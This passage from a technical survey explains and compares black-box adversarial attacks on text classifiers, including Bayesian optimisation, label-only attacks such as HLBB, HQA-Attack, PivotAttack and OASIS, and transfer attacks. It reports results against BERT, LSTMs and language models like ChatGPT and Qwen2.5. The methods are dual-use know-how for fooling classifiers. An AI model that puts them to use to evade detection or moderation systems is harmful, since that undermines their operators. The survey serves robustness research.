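This design is fairer than most tests by an attack's designers, since the Bayesian attack could not gain from looser rules on replacements. TextFooler normally updates its candidate replacements as the text changes, so Lee and colleagues made a version that fixes them at the start, and ran both versions. On AG News, the success rate was 84.2% for the original and 84.7% for the fixed version, so the change did not put TextFooler at a disadvantage.

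The AG News results also provide some evidence, which theory could not, of how many vulnerable texts a greedy attack misses. PWWS fooled BERT on 267 news items, and the Bayesian attack fooled it on 363, including 262 of those 267. For at least 101 items, WordNet's synonyms therefore contained a successful combination that PWWS failed to find. On the 262 items where both attacks succeeded, the Bayesian attack used about half as many queries (154 compared with 311) and changed 14.0% of the words instead of 17.8%. Its lower averages therefore do not come from succeeding on a different set of texts.

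On IMDB, greedy search already succeeded on almost every review, so there was little room for improvement in the success rate. The gap was wider on Yelp with BERT-large, which is about three times the size of the usual BERT. TextFooler fooled it on 68.8% of the reviews with 924 queries, while the Bayesian attack fooled it on 93.9% with 548.

The comparison with the swarm exaggerates how many queries the Bayesian attack saves. The swarm can average 113,343 queries only with the query-heavy mutation that Yoo and colleagues tested, since the version that Zang and colleagues describe sends about 1,200 at most. On IMDB, the Bayesian attack averaged 352 queries, so it would still need fewer than Zang and colleagues' version, but not by the factor of 322 in the table. On AG News, the Bayesian attack averaged 5,176 queries, which is more than 1,200, though Zang and colleagues' version might also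 succeed less often.

### Which parts of the attack matter

Lee and colleagues tested the batches by comparing three ways of choosing texts, all with WordNet synonyms and without post-optimisation. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

| Victim model and dataset | One text at a time | Four with the highest expected improvement | Four varied texts |
|---|---|---|---|
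| BERT, AG News | 76.1%, 126 | 75.9%, 133 | 77.4%, 124 |
| LSTM, AG News | 73.5%, 127 | 74.3%, 127 | 83.2%, 86 |
| BERT, MR | 88.5%, 26 | 87.1%, 28 | 88.3%, 25 |
| LSTM, MR | 93.9%, 18 | 93.6%, 20 | 94.2%, 17 |

Varied batches gave a large benefit only against the LSTM on AG News. The other differences in success rate are less than two percentage points, which is small for a test on 500 texts. It is still useful to know that batches did no harm, because choosing one text at a time lets the attacker update the predictions after every query and might be expected to need fewer queries than choosing four at once.

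In the same results, many of the queries were used to undo changes after the attack had found a successful text. Against BERT on AG News, finding a successful text took 124 queries on average, and the complete attack took 217. On MR the averages were 25 and 94, so almost three-quarters of the queries came after the first success. An attacker who does not care how many words change could skip this stage.

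A test on protein sequences averaging 411 amino acids shows why post-optimisation is needed. Lee and colleagues varied the block size and measured the results before and after this stage.

| Block size | Success rate | Changed, before | Changed, after | Queries, before | Queries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.6% | 3.5% | 1.7% | 186 | 428 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 9.3% | 2.3% | 105 | 293 |
| 80 | 100.0% | 25.1% | 2.6% | 57 | 403 |

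With larger blocks, the attack changed much more of the sequence and succeeded sooner. Post-optimisation then removed most of the changes, but needed about 350 extra queries for blocks of 80.

The published ablations leave open how much the Gaussian process's predictions contribute to these results. On MR, the attack fooled BERT after an average of 25 queries, while TextFooler needs about 18 just to rank the words of an average review. Part of this speed may come from the random texts that change many words at once, rather than from the Gaussian process. Lee and colleagues could have tested this by replacing the Gaussian process with random choices and keeping everything else the same.

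### Computing time and the quality of the texts

A greedy attacker does almost no calculation between queries, whereas a Bayesian attacker has to refit a statistical model after each batch. Lee and colleagues speed up the refitting by taking only three small steps from the previous fit instead of starting again. They report that their attack found successful texts faster than PWWS against the 2019 language model XLNet-large on Yelp reviews. XLNet-large is one of the largest victim models they used, so each query takes relatively long and avoiding one saves more time. Fitting would take up a larger share of the total time against a small, fast classifier.

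The experiments do not show whether the advantage over greedy search would be as large against newer, larger classifiers. Belde and colleagues' results against Llama 3 suggest that it might be small on long reviews, where greedy search succeeded almost every time, and larger on news items, where greedy search left more room for improvement.

Lee and colleagues report no test with human readers in the paper or its appendix. They rely on the candidate sets to preserve the meaning and print some altered texts as examples. In a conference presentation of the attack, they list "disinfect" and "unpolluted" as candidates to replace "clean" in a restaurant review. The attack chose "unpolluted", so the review called the food "gorgeous and exceptionally unpolluted", and BERT labelled it negative. A reader would still recognise the review as favourable but would find the wording strange.

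In another example, which is harder to defend, a customer called a massage "the best" they had ever had, and the attack changed this to "the allright massaging". This removed the strong praise that made the original so clearly positive. Lee and colleagues describe their examples as semantically consistent, but some readers would probably label this one differently.

Fixing the candidate sets at the start may make such problems more common. In the comparison with TextFooler, a sentence encoder checks each substitute as the only change to the original sentence. The attack can then combine any substitutes that passed, but the procedure doesn't check the final text as a whole, so ten replacements that are each acceptable might together change the meaning. TextFooler ran under the same rule, so the comparison is still fair.

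### Earlier attacks on images and graphs

Researchers had used Bayesian optimisation to attack other kinds of classifier before Lee and colleagues applied it to text. *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (2017) proposed it as a general method for attackers who can send only a few queries. The preliminary results were promising, but it was unclear whether the method would work on inputs as large as images. The paper named text as a domain for further tests.

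*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) avoided the size problem for images by having the attacker search for a small, coarse pattern and enlarge it to cover the whole picture, which leaves far fewer numbers to choose. With query budgets of 100 to 200, this attack succeeded more often than existing black-box attacks on three well-known image classifiers. The paper recommended Bayesian optimisation as a standard point of comparison for black-box attacks. Words can't be enlarged in this way, so Lee and colleagues had to divide the text into blocks instead.

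Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021) applied the method to graphs in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*. Graphs represent things such as molecules or social networks as points joined by links. They are closer to text than images are, because an attacker can add or remove a link but cannot change it by a tiny amount. According to Lee and colleagues, this attack predicts scores with a form of linear regression instead of a Gaussian process.

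### Few successors for text classifiers

Since 2022, researchers seem to have done little more with Bayesian optimisation against text classifiers. They have instead applied it to generative language models. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023), which cites Lee and colleagues, uses it for red teaming, the search for inputs that make a model behave badly. *Chatter Attack* (2026) combines a Gaussian process, a kernel for discrete tokens (words or pieces of words) and expected improvement, much as Lee and colleagues do. Its purpose is to make a language model use excessive computing resources, not to change a label.

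Recent papers on text classifiers seldom include a Bayesian attack in their comparisons. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), which studies attacks on detectors of machine-generated text, compares its method with seven other query-based attacks, none of them Bayesian. The evidence that Bayesian optimisation beats greedy search on text therefore still comes mainly from the people who designed the Bayesian attack.

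Some newer attacks also learn from earlier queries, but in simpler ways. *Frauds Bargain Attack* (2023) and *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) use Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which proposes random changes and accepts each one with a probability that depends on how good the resulting text is. The second attack also undoes unnecessary changes at the end, as post-optimisation does.

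Ni, Gong and Liu (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Attacks to Language Models via Rare Event Simulation*, start by giving all candidates for a word the same probability. In each round, the attacker draws 100 texts using these probabilities and keeps roughly the best half. A candidate's new probability is the share of the kept texts that use it. The attack runs for at most 50 rounds, so it can send up to 5,000 queries.

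In the three-word example, suppose the first draw contains each of the eight combinations equally often. If we ignore the part of the score that rewards similarity to the original, the best half consists of the texts that change all three words, A and B, B and C, or only C. Half of these texts change A, three-quarters change B, and three-quarters change C. In the next round, the chance that a text changes both A and B rises from 25% to 37.5%. The method thus moves towards the right combination even though it learns about each word separately.

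Ni and colleagues report that this attack fooled a BERT-type classifier on 98.0% of AG News items, compared with 93.4% for the particle swarm and 89.3% for TextFooler. They did not compare the attack with the Blockwise Bayesian Attack. Their review of search methods covers ranking, genetic and sampling methods but has no category for Bayesian optimisation.

An attacker with many similar texts can save more queries by finding effective replacements in advance. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) collect replacements that have already fooled a sentiment classifier and score each by how strongly and how often it changes the label. They build separate dictionaries for positive and negative texts because a replacement that works in one direction seldom works in reverse. For example, changing "brilliant" to "brainy" can make the classifier label a positive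 review negative, but the reverse change does not necessarily make it label a negative review positive.

To attack a new text, the attacker applies the highest-scoring replacements until the label changes, then undoes any that were unnecessary. Enhos and colleagues report a success rate of 99.70% with an average of 27.49 queries. That average excludes the queries used to build the dictionary from a large number of attacks on IMDB reviews. The Bayesian attack starts afresh with every text, so it needs no such preparation.

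## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Label-only attackers have no scores to compare, so most of them first find any altered text that the classifier gets wrong, however badly it reads. They then move it back towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong.

### Why working backwards helps

In the three-word example, an attacker who starts with all three words changed needs four queries:

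| Words changed | Label returned | What the attacker does next |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Negative | Tries restoring C |
| A and B | Negative | Leaves C restored and tries restoring A |
| B | Positive | Changes A again and tries restoring B |
| A | Positive | Changes B again and stops |

The labels are informative here because the text is close to the point where the predicted label changes. Undoing some replacements brings back the correct label and undoing others doesn't, so the attacker can tell which replacements matter.

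The result still depends on the starting text. Suppose that changing only a fourth word, D, would fool the classifier. If the attacker's random starting text changes A and B but not D, the attack will end with two changes, because restoring either word brings back the correct label. It will never find the text that changes only D.

### Restoring words and searching for similarity

The label-only attack that Maheshwary and colleagues proposed in 2020, which several later papers call HLBB, has three stages:

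1. The attacker picks 30% of the word positions at random and replaces the words there one at a time. Each replacement is a random choice from up to 50 near-synonyms with the same part of speech. The attacker stops when the label changes, and the attack fails if it never does.
2. The attacker tests each replaced word to see whether restoring it alone keeps the wrong label. Starting with the restorations that bring the text closest to the original, the attacker makes them one after another until the next one would bring back the correct label.
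3. A genetic algorithm improves the result. Without scores, fitness is the altered text's similarity to the original according to a sentence encoder, and every member of the population has to keep the wrong label.

Mutation in the third stage tries to restore one word. If that fails, it tries each of the word's synonyms and keeps the most similar text that still fools the classifier. One mutation takes up to 51 queries, so a round with a population of 30 can take about 1,500.

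Most of the improvement comes from restoring original words, which takes far fewer queries than the genetic algorithm. On IMDB reviews, the random start changed 20.1% of the words. Restoring words reduced this to 6.0%, and adding the genetic algorithm reduced it to 3.1%.

HLBB reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News to 5.8% by changing 12.2% of the words, while TextFooler reduced it to 12.5% by changing 22.0%. HLBB did better even though it used less of the model's output, but the two attacks follow different rules. TextFooler rejects replacements below a minimum similarity and stops at its first success, whereas HLBB sets no minimum and keeps improving the text after it succeeds. Maheshwary and colleagues compare accuracy, changed words and grammar, but not the number of queries, which can be very large for HLBB.

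Some of HLBB's successes are invalid. In one entailment example, the premise is that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the hypothesis is that a 90-minute journey could take us to larger ski resorts. HLBB replaced "ski" with "skating" in the hypothesis, and BERT's prediction changed from "entailment" to "neutral". The new prediction is correct, since the premise doesn't mention skating.

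### Estimating a direction between word vectors

TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, both from 2022, are designed to use fewer queries than a genetic algorithm. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how they work. Both begin with the same kind of random start. TextHoaxer then represents the altered text as a table of shifts, one for each word, from the original word's vector to its replacement's. It adjusts the shifts to make the text more similar to the original while keeping the shifts small and few. LeapAttack moves the text close to the point where the label changes, estimates from random samples which way to move the word vectors, and picks real words that lie in that direction.

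Liu and colleagues consider these estimates inaccurate and wasteful of queries. Their attack, HQA-Attack, differs from its predecessors in two ways. The first is the order in which it restores words. HLBB calculates the order once, while HQA-Attack recalculates it after each restoration, because every restoration changes how much the next one would help. Recalculating requires no queries because the sentence encoder runs on the attacker's computer. When Liu and colleagues added only this step to LeapAttack, similarity rose by 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points across five datasets against WordCNN.

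The second difference is how it improves the replacements that remain. For each one, the attacker:

1. draws five random synonyms of the original word, queries the victim model with each, and keeps the one that gives the most similar text with the wrong label;
2. draws five synonyms of that word and measures how each would affect the similarity, without any queries;
3. combines the results into a direction, moving towards words that raise the similarity and away from words that lower it;
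4. picks the allowed replacement that lies closest to that direction and keeps the wrong label.

Suppose the word from step 1 gives a similarity of 0.80, and two of its synonyms give 0.86 and 0.78. The differences are +0.06 and −0.02. Dividing each by the sum of their sizes, 0.08, gives weights of 0.75 and −0.25. The direction is three-quarters of the step towards the first synonym minus a quarter of the step towards the second.

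The table shows results against BERT with a budget of 1,000 queries. Each cell gives the average similarity and the share of words changed.

| Dataset | HLBB | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.63, 14.5% | 0.67, 11.9% | 0.62, 14.6% | 0.74, 11.1% |
| AG News | 0.61, 17.8% | 0.63, 15.8% | 0.63, 16.1% | 0.74, 11.0% |
| Yelp | 0.72, 10.4% | 0.74, 9.6% | 0.73, 9.9% | 0.82, 6.8% |
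| IMDB | 0.83, 5.6% | 0.85, 5.2% | 0.84, 5.0% | 0.89, 3.6% |

TextHoaxer and LeapAttack barely improve on the genetic algorithm, while HQA-Attack is clearly ahead of all three. But HQA-Attack chooses words by their similarity score, so its texts will naturally do well when researchers judge them by that score. It also changes a smaller share of the words, which is more independent evidence of its advantage. Liu and colleagues report that it also has an advantage on two commercial services.

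The table has no success rates because all four attacks used the same random start, so they succeeded on the same texts. That start, which replaced words with random near-synonyms, cut BERT's accuracy to between 0.1% and 2.8%, depending on the dataset. It also badly distorted the texts. Against WordCNN, it changed 31% to 43% of the words, and the average similarity was between 0.18 and 0.35.

A label-only attacker who may change any number of words can succeed almost every time without a clever search. The search matters only because researchers limit how much of the text may change, and the success rate depends on that limit.

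### Learning from the labels along the way

HLBB uses each label only to accept or reject a text. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also uses the labels to estimate which words matter. It keeps a table with a weight for every candidate of every word, all starting at zero. The importance of a word's position is the sum of the weights in that word's row.

After a random start, the attacker repeatedly picks up to five replaced words, favouring positions of low importance, and either restores the original word or tries another candidate at each position. If the text still fools the classifier, each new word's score rises by 0.5 and the score of the word it displaced falls by 1, so the position's total falls by 0.5. If the correct label returns, the attacker goes back to the previous text, lowers each new word's score by 0.5 and raises the displaced word's score by 1.

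In the three-word example, suppose the attacker has restored C and now tries to restore A. The correct label returns, so A's total rises to 0.5 while B's stays at zero. The chance of picking a position is proportional to 1 − 1/(1 + e^−W), where W is its total, so the attacker tries B next 57% of the time and A 43%. Over many such updates in a long review, the attacker becomes less likely to try undoing the replacements needed to keep the wrong label. The attacker also keeps a population of four texts and combines pairs of them, using the totals to choose between their words.

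Yu and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 queries, four synonyms per word, and changes to at most 25% of the words. TextHacker fooled BERT on 81.5% of IMDB reviews, compared with 77.0% for HLBB and 78.8% for TextHoaxer. On AG News, the figures were 63.2%, 54.7% and 52.0%, in the same order.

TextHacker also beat two score-based attacks on IMDB. Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack reached 50.9% and the particle swarm attack reached 60.3%, since neither works well on long texts with so few queries. On MR's short sentences, the particle swarm attack was slightly ahead of TextHacker, at 74.4% to 73.1%.

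The weight table did little to raise the success rate. Without it, the attack still fooled BERT on 79.6% of IMDB reviews, but it changed 6.2% of the words instead of 3.4%. A good word ranking had a similar effect in greedy attacks.

### Working outwards from the original

A random start uses up queries before the attacker has a text worth keeping. This is a serious drawback under the budget in *LimeAttack*, where Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) allow only 100 queries per text. They justify the small budget by citing services such as Hugging Face, which limited free users to about 200 calls a minute. An attacker could wait for the next minute, so the budget is stricter than this example requires. It is more realistic for services that charge for each call or watch for suspicious use.

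LimeAttack starts from the original text and ranks its words. Deleting one word rarely changes the label, so the attacker hides several at once. For a text of n words, the attacker makes n copies, masks a random selection of words in each, and queries them all. The attacker then fits a linear model that predicts the label from the words left visible:

g = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if word i is visible and 0 if it is masked, and θᵢ is the word's importance. This technique, called LIME, comes from research on explaining classifiers' decisions. It works only if at least some of the masked copies change the label, because otherwise there are no differences for the model to fit.

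The attacker then replaces words in order of importance, using beam search. Because the attacker sees no scores, it sorts the possible texts by their similarity to the original and keeps about ten. A third of these are the most similar, a third the least similar and a third random. The least similar texts are included because they are more likely to change the label. Against BERT on MR, with 1,000 queries, this mixture succeeded on 39.3% of the sentences. Keeping only the most similar texts gave 35.8%, and keeping only the least similar gave 31.5%. Choosing the words at random instead of by importance gave 30.1%.

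With 100 queries and at most 10% of words changed, LimeAttack narrowly beat other attacks. It fooled BERT on 29.2% of MR sentences, against 27.0% for the next best attack, and on 14.6% of AG News items, against 13.7%. Yahoo Answers texts average about 150 words, so querying one masked copy per word would exceed the budget before the attacker replaced anything. The attack presumably uses fewer copies there.

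*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, March 2026) also works outwards. Its authors argue that LimeAttack scores each word separately and misses groups of words that act together. PivotAttack looks for a "pivot set", a small group of words that keeps the label from changing. To test a set, the attacker keeps its words, masks others at random, and estimates the probability that the label stays the same. The set qualifies if this probability is at least 0.85. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" does not qualify by itself, but "great" and "character" together do.

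Finding such a set is a multi-armed bandit problem, like a gambler's choice between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate set is a machine, and each query with a randomly masked text is one play. KL-LUCB keeps an upper and a lower bound on each set's probability and queries the sets that are hardest to tell apart. It may use up to 80% of the query budget. The attacker then replaces the pivot words and, if that fails, moves on to the other words in order of their estimated probabilities.

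The method solves the three-word example if masking a word has the same effect as replacing it. As long as A stays, all four combinations of the other two words give "positive", so the probability of "positive" is 1. The same is true of B. If C stays, one of the four combinations, changing both A and B, gives "negative", so the probability of "positive" is 0.75. The attacker might choose A as the pivot and replace it, which fails. The attacker then replaces B as well, which fools the classifier.

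KL-LUCB guarantees that the probability for the chosen set is within ε of the best, with a confidence of at least 1 − δ. Liang and colleagues set ε to 0.9 and δ to 0.85, which guarantees only that the set comes within 0.9 of the best at least 15% of the time. Because this guarantee is so weak, the evidence for the bandit procedure has to come from experiments. Removing the procedure reduced the success rate on MR from 49.8% to 46.3%.

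With 100 queries, PivotAttack fooled BERT on 47.5% of MR sentences, compared with 41.3% for the next best attack. But PivotAttack loosens its limit on changed words as long as it has queries left. When Liang and colleagues fixed the limit at 10% of words, its success rate against an LSTM fell from 50.6% to 47.2% on MR and from 16.8% to 14.4% on Yelp, slightly below LimeAttack's 48.3% on MR and TextHacker's 14.5% on Yelp, the best competing results. PivotAttack's lead in these two tests therefore comes from the looser limit rather than from a better search method, unless the competing attacks also had the looser limit.

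Changing the words that a label depends on also makes invalid texts more likely. In "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", PivotAttack selects "hard" and "resist", and Liang and colleagues praise the choice because changing these words destroys the positive sentiment. But if the sentiment changes, so does the correct label, and a different prediction would be correct.

### One attack under three sets of rules

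HLBB is a standard point of comparison, so its results show how much the rules matter. The table gives its success rate against BERT in three papers. The success rates in the first row are calculated from Maheshwary and colleagues' accuracy figures.

| Test | Synonyms per word | Most words changed | Query limit | MR | AG News | Yahoo Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maheshwary and colleagues | 50 | 25% | None stated | 91% | 94% | 90% |
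| Yu and colleagues | 4 | 25% | 2,000 | 66% | 55% | 82% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 50 | 10% | 100 | 27% | 13% | 36% |

The first and last rows probably use the same victim model, since both papers report the same accuracy before the attack. On AG News, the stricter rules reduce the success rate from 94% to 13%, which is a much larger difference than those between rival attacks under the same rules.

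### Running three attacks in sequence

Attacks that search in different ways tend to succeed on different texts. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) therefore runs three label-only attacks one after another. Each starts from the original text and uses whatever queries remain from a total budget of 1,000. The sequence ends when an attack finds a text that gets the wrong label, changes at most 10% of the words and has a similarity to the original of at least 0.9.

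Chen and colleagues choose from seven attacks: TextHoaxer, LeapAttack, TextHacker, LimeAttack, HQA-Attack, SSPAttack and VIWHard. SSPAttack also starts from a text that already fools the classifier and undoes unnecessary replacements. VIWHard identifies important words with a network trained on a local model and takes replacements from a masked language model.

A genetic algorithm searches for a good sequence, using a population of three-attack sequences instead of altered texts. A child takes the first part of one parent's sequence and fills the remaining places with attacks from the other parent, in order and without repeats. Mutation swaps two attacks or brings in a new one. Each sequence gets two scores, its success rate and the share of words it changes, from a trial against BERT on 100 MR sentences.

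The search ended with 11 sequences, none of which was worse than another on both measures. To pick one, Chen and colleagues calculate:

closeness = d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻)

Here d⁺ is the distance to an ideal point with the highest success rate and the fewest changes among the 11, and d⁻ is the distance to the point with the lowest success rate and the most changes. The winner was HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. This sequence was used unchanged on every other dataset and victim model.

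The genetic algorithm seems unnecessary because seven attacks allow only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 sequences. A population of 30 that produces 30 children in each of ten rounds would need up to 330 trials, so testing every sequence might have taken less work.

The table shows success rates against Qwen2.5, an open language model from Alibaba. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers trained the model further for the task, and "zero-shot" means they only gave it instructions. The last row is a manual combination of two attacks, GSWSE followed by TextFooler, from OpenFact, an earlier project on deceiving fact-checking systems.

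| Attack | SST-2, fine-tuned | Yelp, fine-tuned | SST-2, zero-shot | Yelp, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 42.0% | 64.2% | 48.7% | 40.1% |
| HQA-Attack | 37.5% | 61.3% | 18.5% | 16.1% |
| LeapAttack | 35.4% | 58.8% | 34.6% | 32.2% |
| TextHoaxer | 29.2% | 42.4% | 11.6% | 9.5% |
| SSPAttack | 23.9% | 38.5% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| LimeAttack | 22.9% | 16.2% | 47.2% | 38.3% |
| TextHacker | 18.7% | 32.0% | 17.1% | 13.4% |
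| VIWHard | 17.7% | 10.4% | 45.4% | 36.1% |
| GSWSE, then TextFooler | 41.6% | 56.4% | 31.5% | 26.3% |

OASIS had the highest success rate in all 20 combinations of victim model and dataset that Chen and colleagues tested. Its lead over the next best attack ranged from 0.3 to 7.9 percentage points, with a median of about two. On SST-2 with the fine-tuned model, it beat the manual combination by only 0.4 points. It beat HQA-Attack by 0.8 points on AG News and 0.7 on Yahoo Answers.

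The practical advantage of a sequence of attacks may be that the attacker doesn't need to know which one suits the victim model. The sequence includes both HQA-Attack, which does well against the fine-tuned model and poorly against the zero-shot one, and VIWHard, which does the reverse.

The order of attacks matters a great deal on long texts. Running VIWHard, then HQA-Attack, then TextHoaxer succeeded on only 27.3% of Yahoo Answers texts, about half the success rate of HQA-Attack alone, probably because VIWHard used up most of the shared budget. On the short sentences of SST-2, the same sequence reached 40.8%, close to the 42.0% of the chosen sequence.

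### Problems with the OASIS comparison

Chen and colleagues also tested a sequence of the three attacks that did best individually in the MR trial, starting with HQA-Attack. On Yahoo Answers, this sequence succeeded on 49.5% of the texts, while HQA-Attack alone succeeded on 55.8%. These two results are hard to reconcile, because adding attacks to the end of a sequence can't undo earlier successes.

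HQA-Attack alone changed 2.4% of the words on average, while OASIS, which runs HQA-Attack first and then other attacks, changed 4.4%. If OASIS had kept all of HQA-Attack's results and added the extra 0.7 points of successes at the maximum of 10% changed words, its average would have been only about 2.5%. HQA-Attack must therefore run differently inside OASIS. It may stop at the first acceptable text instead of using its remaining queries to undo more changes. So comparing OASIS with HQA-Attack alone doesn't isolate the benefit of the added attacks.

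On SST-2, the rules also leave few candidates to search. The attacker can change at most 10% of the words, which allows one change in a typical 17-word sentence and none in a sentence of fewer than ten words. With 50 substitutes per word, a 17-word sentence has at most 850 altered versions. An attacker with 1,000 queries could try them all and find any that succeed. Chen and colleagues do not include this exhaustive search in their comparison.

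The limits on changed words and similarity also let through odd sentences. One printed example of a successful attack begins "smoothly speaking we're in all of me territory again", which is strange, and another begins "coldly are now two signs", which is ungrammatical. The minimum similarity of 0.9 may reject few texts that meet the word limit. In Zhu and colleagues' test on SST-2, which also allowed at most 10% changed words, the average similarity was between 0.96 and 0.99 for every attack.

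### Results on language models

Zhu and colleagues ran LimeAttack against several language models on 100 MR sentences, with 100 queries each. It succeeded on 61% of attempts against GPT-3 and 25% against ChatGPT. The more accurate models were generally harder to fool. Before the attack, GPT-3 labelled 82% of the sentences correctly and ChatGPT 92%. The tested versions of both models are now several generations old.

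Liang and colleagues tested more recent but very small models, Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. PivotAttack's highest success rate, 93.5%, was on Yahoo Answers against zero-shot Qwen2.5. Before any attack, that model picked the correct topic out of ten only 23.7% of the time, so many of its correct answers were probably fragile. After fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 64.0%, the success rate fell to 46.2%. On Yelp, where the fine-tuned model was 98.3% accurate, PivotAttack succeeded only 3.9% of the time.

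The results for zero-shot Qwen2.5 also differ between papers, even though *PivotAttack* and *OASIS* share two authors. On SST-2, Liang and colleagues report a success rate of 42.5% for TextHoaxer with 100 queries, while Chen and colleagues report 11.6% with 1,000. For TextHacker, the figures are 45.2% and 17.1%. A larger budget should not make an attack weaker, but the minimum similarity in *OASIS* may account for part of the gap, as may Liang and colleagues' exclusion of sentences with ten words or fewer. Neither explains why LimeAttack's result hardly changed, at 49.6% and 47.2%. Until someone explains the difference, the low success rates of several attacks against the zero-shot model are weak evidence that it resists them.

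## Attacks prepared on other models: transfer, model copying and trained attackers

The attacks described so far query the victim model tens to thousands of times for each text. An attacker can instead do most of this work in advance on another model. In the simplest transfer attack, the attacker runs an attack such as PWWS or TextFooler against a surrogate model, where queries are limited only by computing time, and sends the victim just the finished text.

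Some attackers also query the victim model during preparation, either to label texts for training a copy of it or to train a program that alters texts. These attacks then need few queries for each new text, but published query counts usually leave out the queries made during preparation.

### What a transfer rate measures

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the transfer rate, which it calls the fooling rate, as Q/P, where P is the number of altered inputs that fool the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fool the victim. The survey is mostly about images, but the same measure works for text.

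The calculation leaves out every text for which the attack failed on the surrogate. Suppose an attacker tries two surrogates on the same 100 texts, one easy to fool and one hard:

| | Easy surrogate | Hard surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that fool the surrogate | 60 | 20 |
| Of those, texts that also fool the victim | 24 | 12 |
| Transfer rate | 40% | 60% |
| Attack success rate | 24% | 12% |

The hard surrogate has the higher transfer rate, but an attacker who uses it fools the victim half as often. The few texts that fool this surrogate may be ones that any classifier easily gets wrong, or ones that the attack altered most.

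The attacker can also send the victim the attempts that failed on the surrogate. If 4 of the 40 failures on the easy surrogate fool the victim, the attack success rate rises to 28%, while the transfer rate stays at 40%.

### What makes a text transfer

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, compared 63 classifiers on MR and AG News. The classifiers differed in four ways:

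- architecture: an LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM (which reads the text in both directions), a convolutional network, or BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT;
- tokenisation, or how the classifier divides up a text: into words, characters, both, or (in the BERT family) fragments of words;
- embeddings, the word vectors the classifier starts with: random numbers or one of three published sets (GloVe, word2vec and fastText);
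- capacity, the number of layers.

Yuan and colleagues attacked each classifier on 1,000 texts, using PWWS and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. They then tested 500 of the successful adversarial texts on the other classifiers.

Some victims are easier to fool than others, whichever surrogate is used. To allow for this, Yuan and colleagues trained each classifier twice from different random starting values and measured how often texts that fooled one version fooled the other, which they call the base rate. If a victim's base rate is 60% and texts from a different kind of surrogate fool it 50% of the time, the shortfall is 10 percentage points. The table gives the average shortfall when the surrogate and victim differ in one respect.

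| Difference | AG News, PWWS | MR, PWWS | AG News, genetic | MR, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Embeddings | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Capacity | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Tokenisation mattered most in all four tests, but with the genetic attack every shortfall is small, and Yuan and colleagues do not explain why. The comparison also doesn't fully separate the effect of tokenisation from that of embeddings, because the classifiers that read both words and characters start from another set of pretrained vectors, called ELMo.

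One example in the paper suggests why tokenisation matters. It shows how much each classifier's confidence falls when another word replaces "Storage" in a news item about HP. For every word-level classifier, "entrepot", "storehouse" and "warehousing" have exactly the same effect, probably because none of them is in the classifier's vocabulary and it treats them all as the same unknown word. A rare synonym can therefore fool many word-level classifiers by removing information. It is less likely to fool a classifier that reads characters or word fragments, which can still use parts of the word.

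The next table shows transfer rates between architectures, for PWWS on AG News.

| Surrogate | Victim: LSTM | Victim: bidirectional LSTM | Victim: convolutional | Victim: BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| Convolutional | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

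BERT's advantage over LSTMs as a surrogate seems to come mainly from how the transfer rate is calculated. Texts crafted on the BERT family fooled LSTMs almost twice as often as the reverse (35.7% against 19.0%), but these rates leave out the texts on which PWWS failed. In a separate test on AG News, PWWS fooled an LSTM on 64.1% of the items and BERT on 33.2%. Combining the two tests, an attacker would succeed on about 12% of all items in either direction (64.1% × 19.0% from LSTM to BERT, and 33.2% × 35.7% from BERT to LSTM). These are rough estimates because the two tests cover different sets of models.

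### Choosing several surrogates

A text that fools several different surrogates is more likely to fool an unfamiliar victim. Yuan and colleagues therefore average the scores of several surrogates and attack this ensemble as if it were one model.

There are about 68 million ways to choose six classifiers out of 63, so they use a genetic algorithm to search for a good ensemble. For each victim, they find the member whose texts transfer to it best and take the lower of that member's transfer rates for the two attacks. The ensemble's fitness is the average of these rates over all victims.

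Suppose one surrogate's transfer rates to three victims are 50%, 20% and 30%, and another's are 30%, 40% and 20%. The best rates for each victim are 50%, 40% and 30%, so the pair's fitness is 40%. This calculation needs only the rates for individual surrogates, so the attacker doesn't have to craft new texts for every possible ensemble. It assumes that surrogates that do well separately will also do well together.

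The chosen ensembles beat single surrogates and, in most cases, ensembles picked by a senior researcher. Some exceeded the average base rate, so they worked better than a single surrogate with the victim's own design. Gains were smaller beyond six members. But the ensembles were chosen using the same victims they were tested on, and all 63 classifiers were trained on the same data. An outside attacker would often lack both advantages.

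### Replacement rules that need no queries

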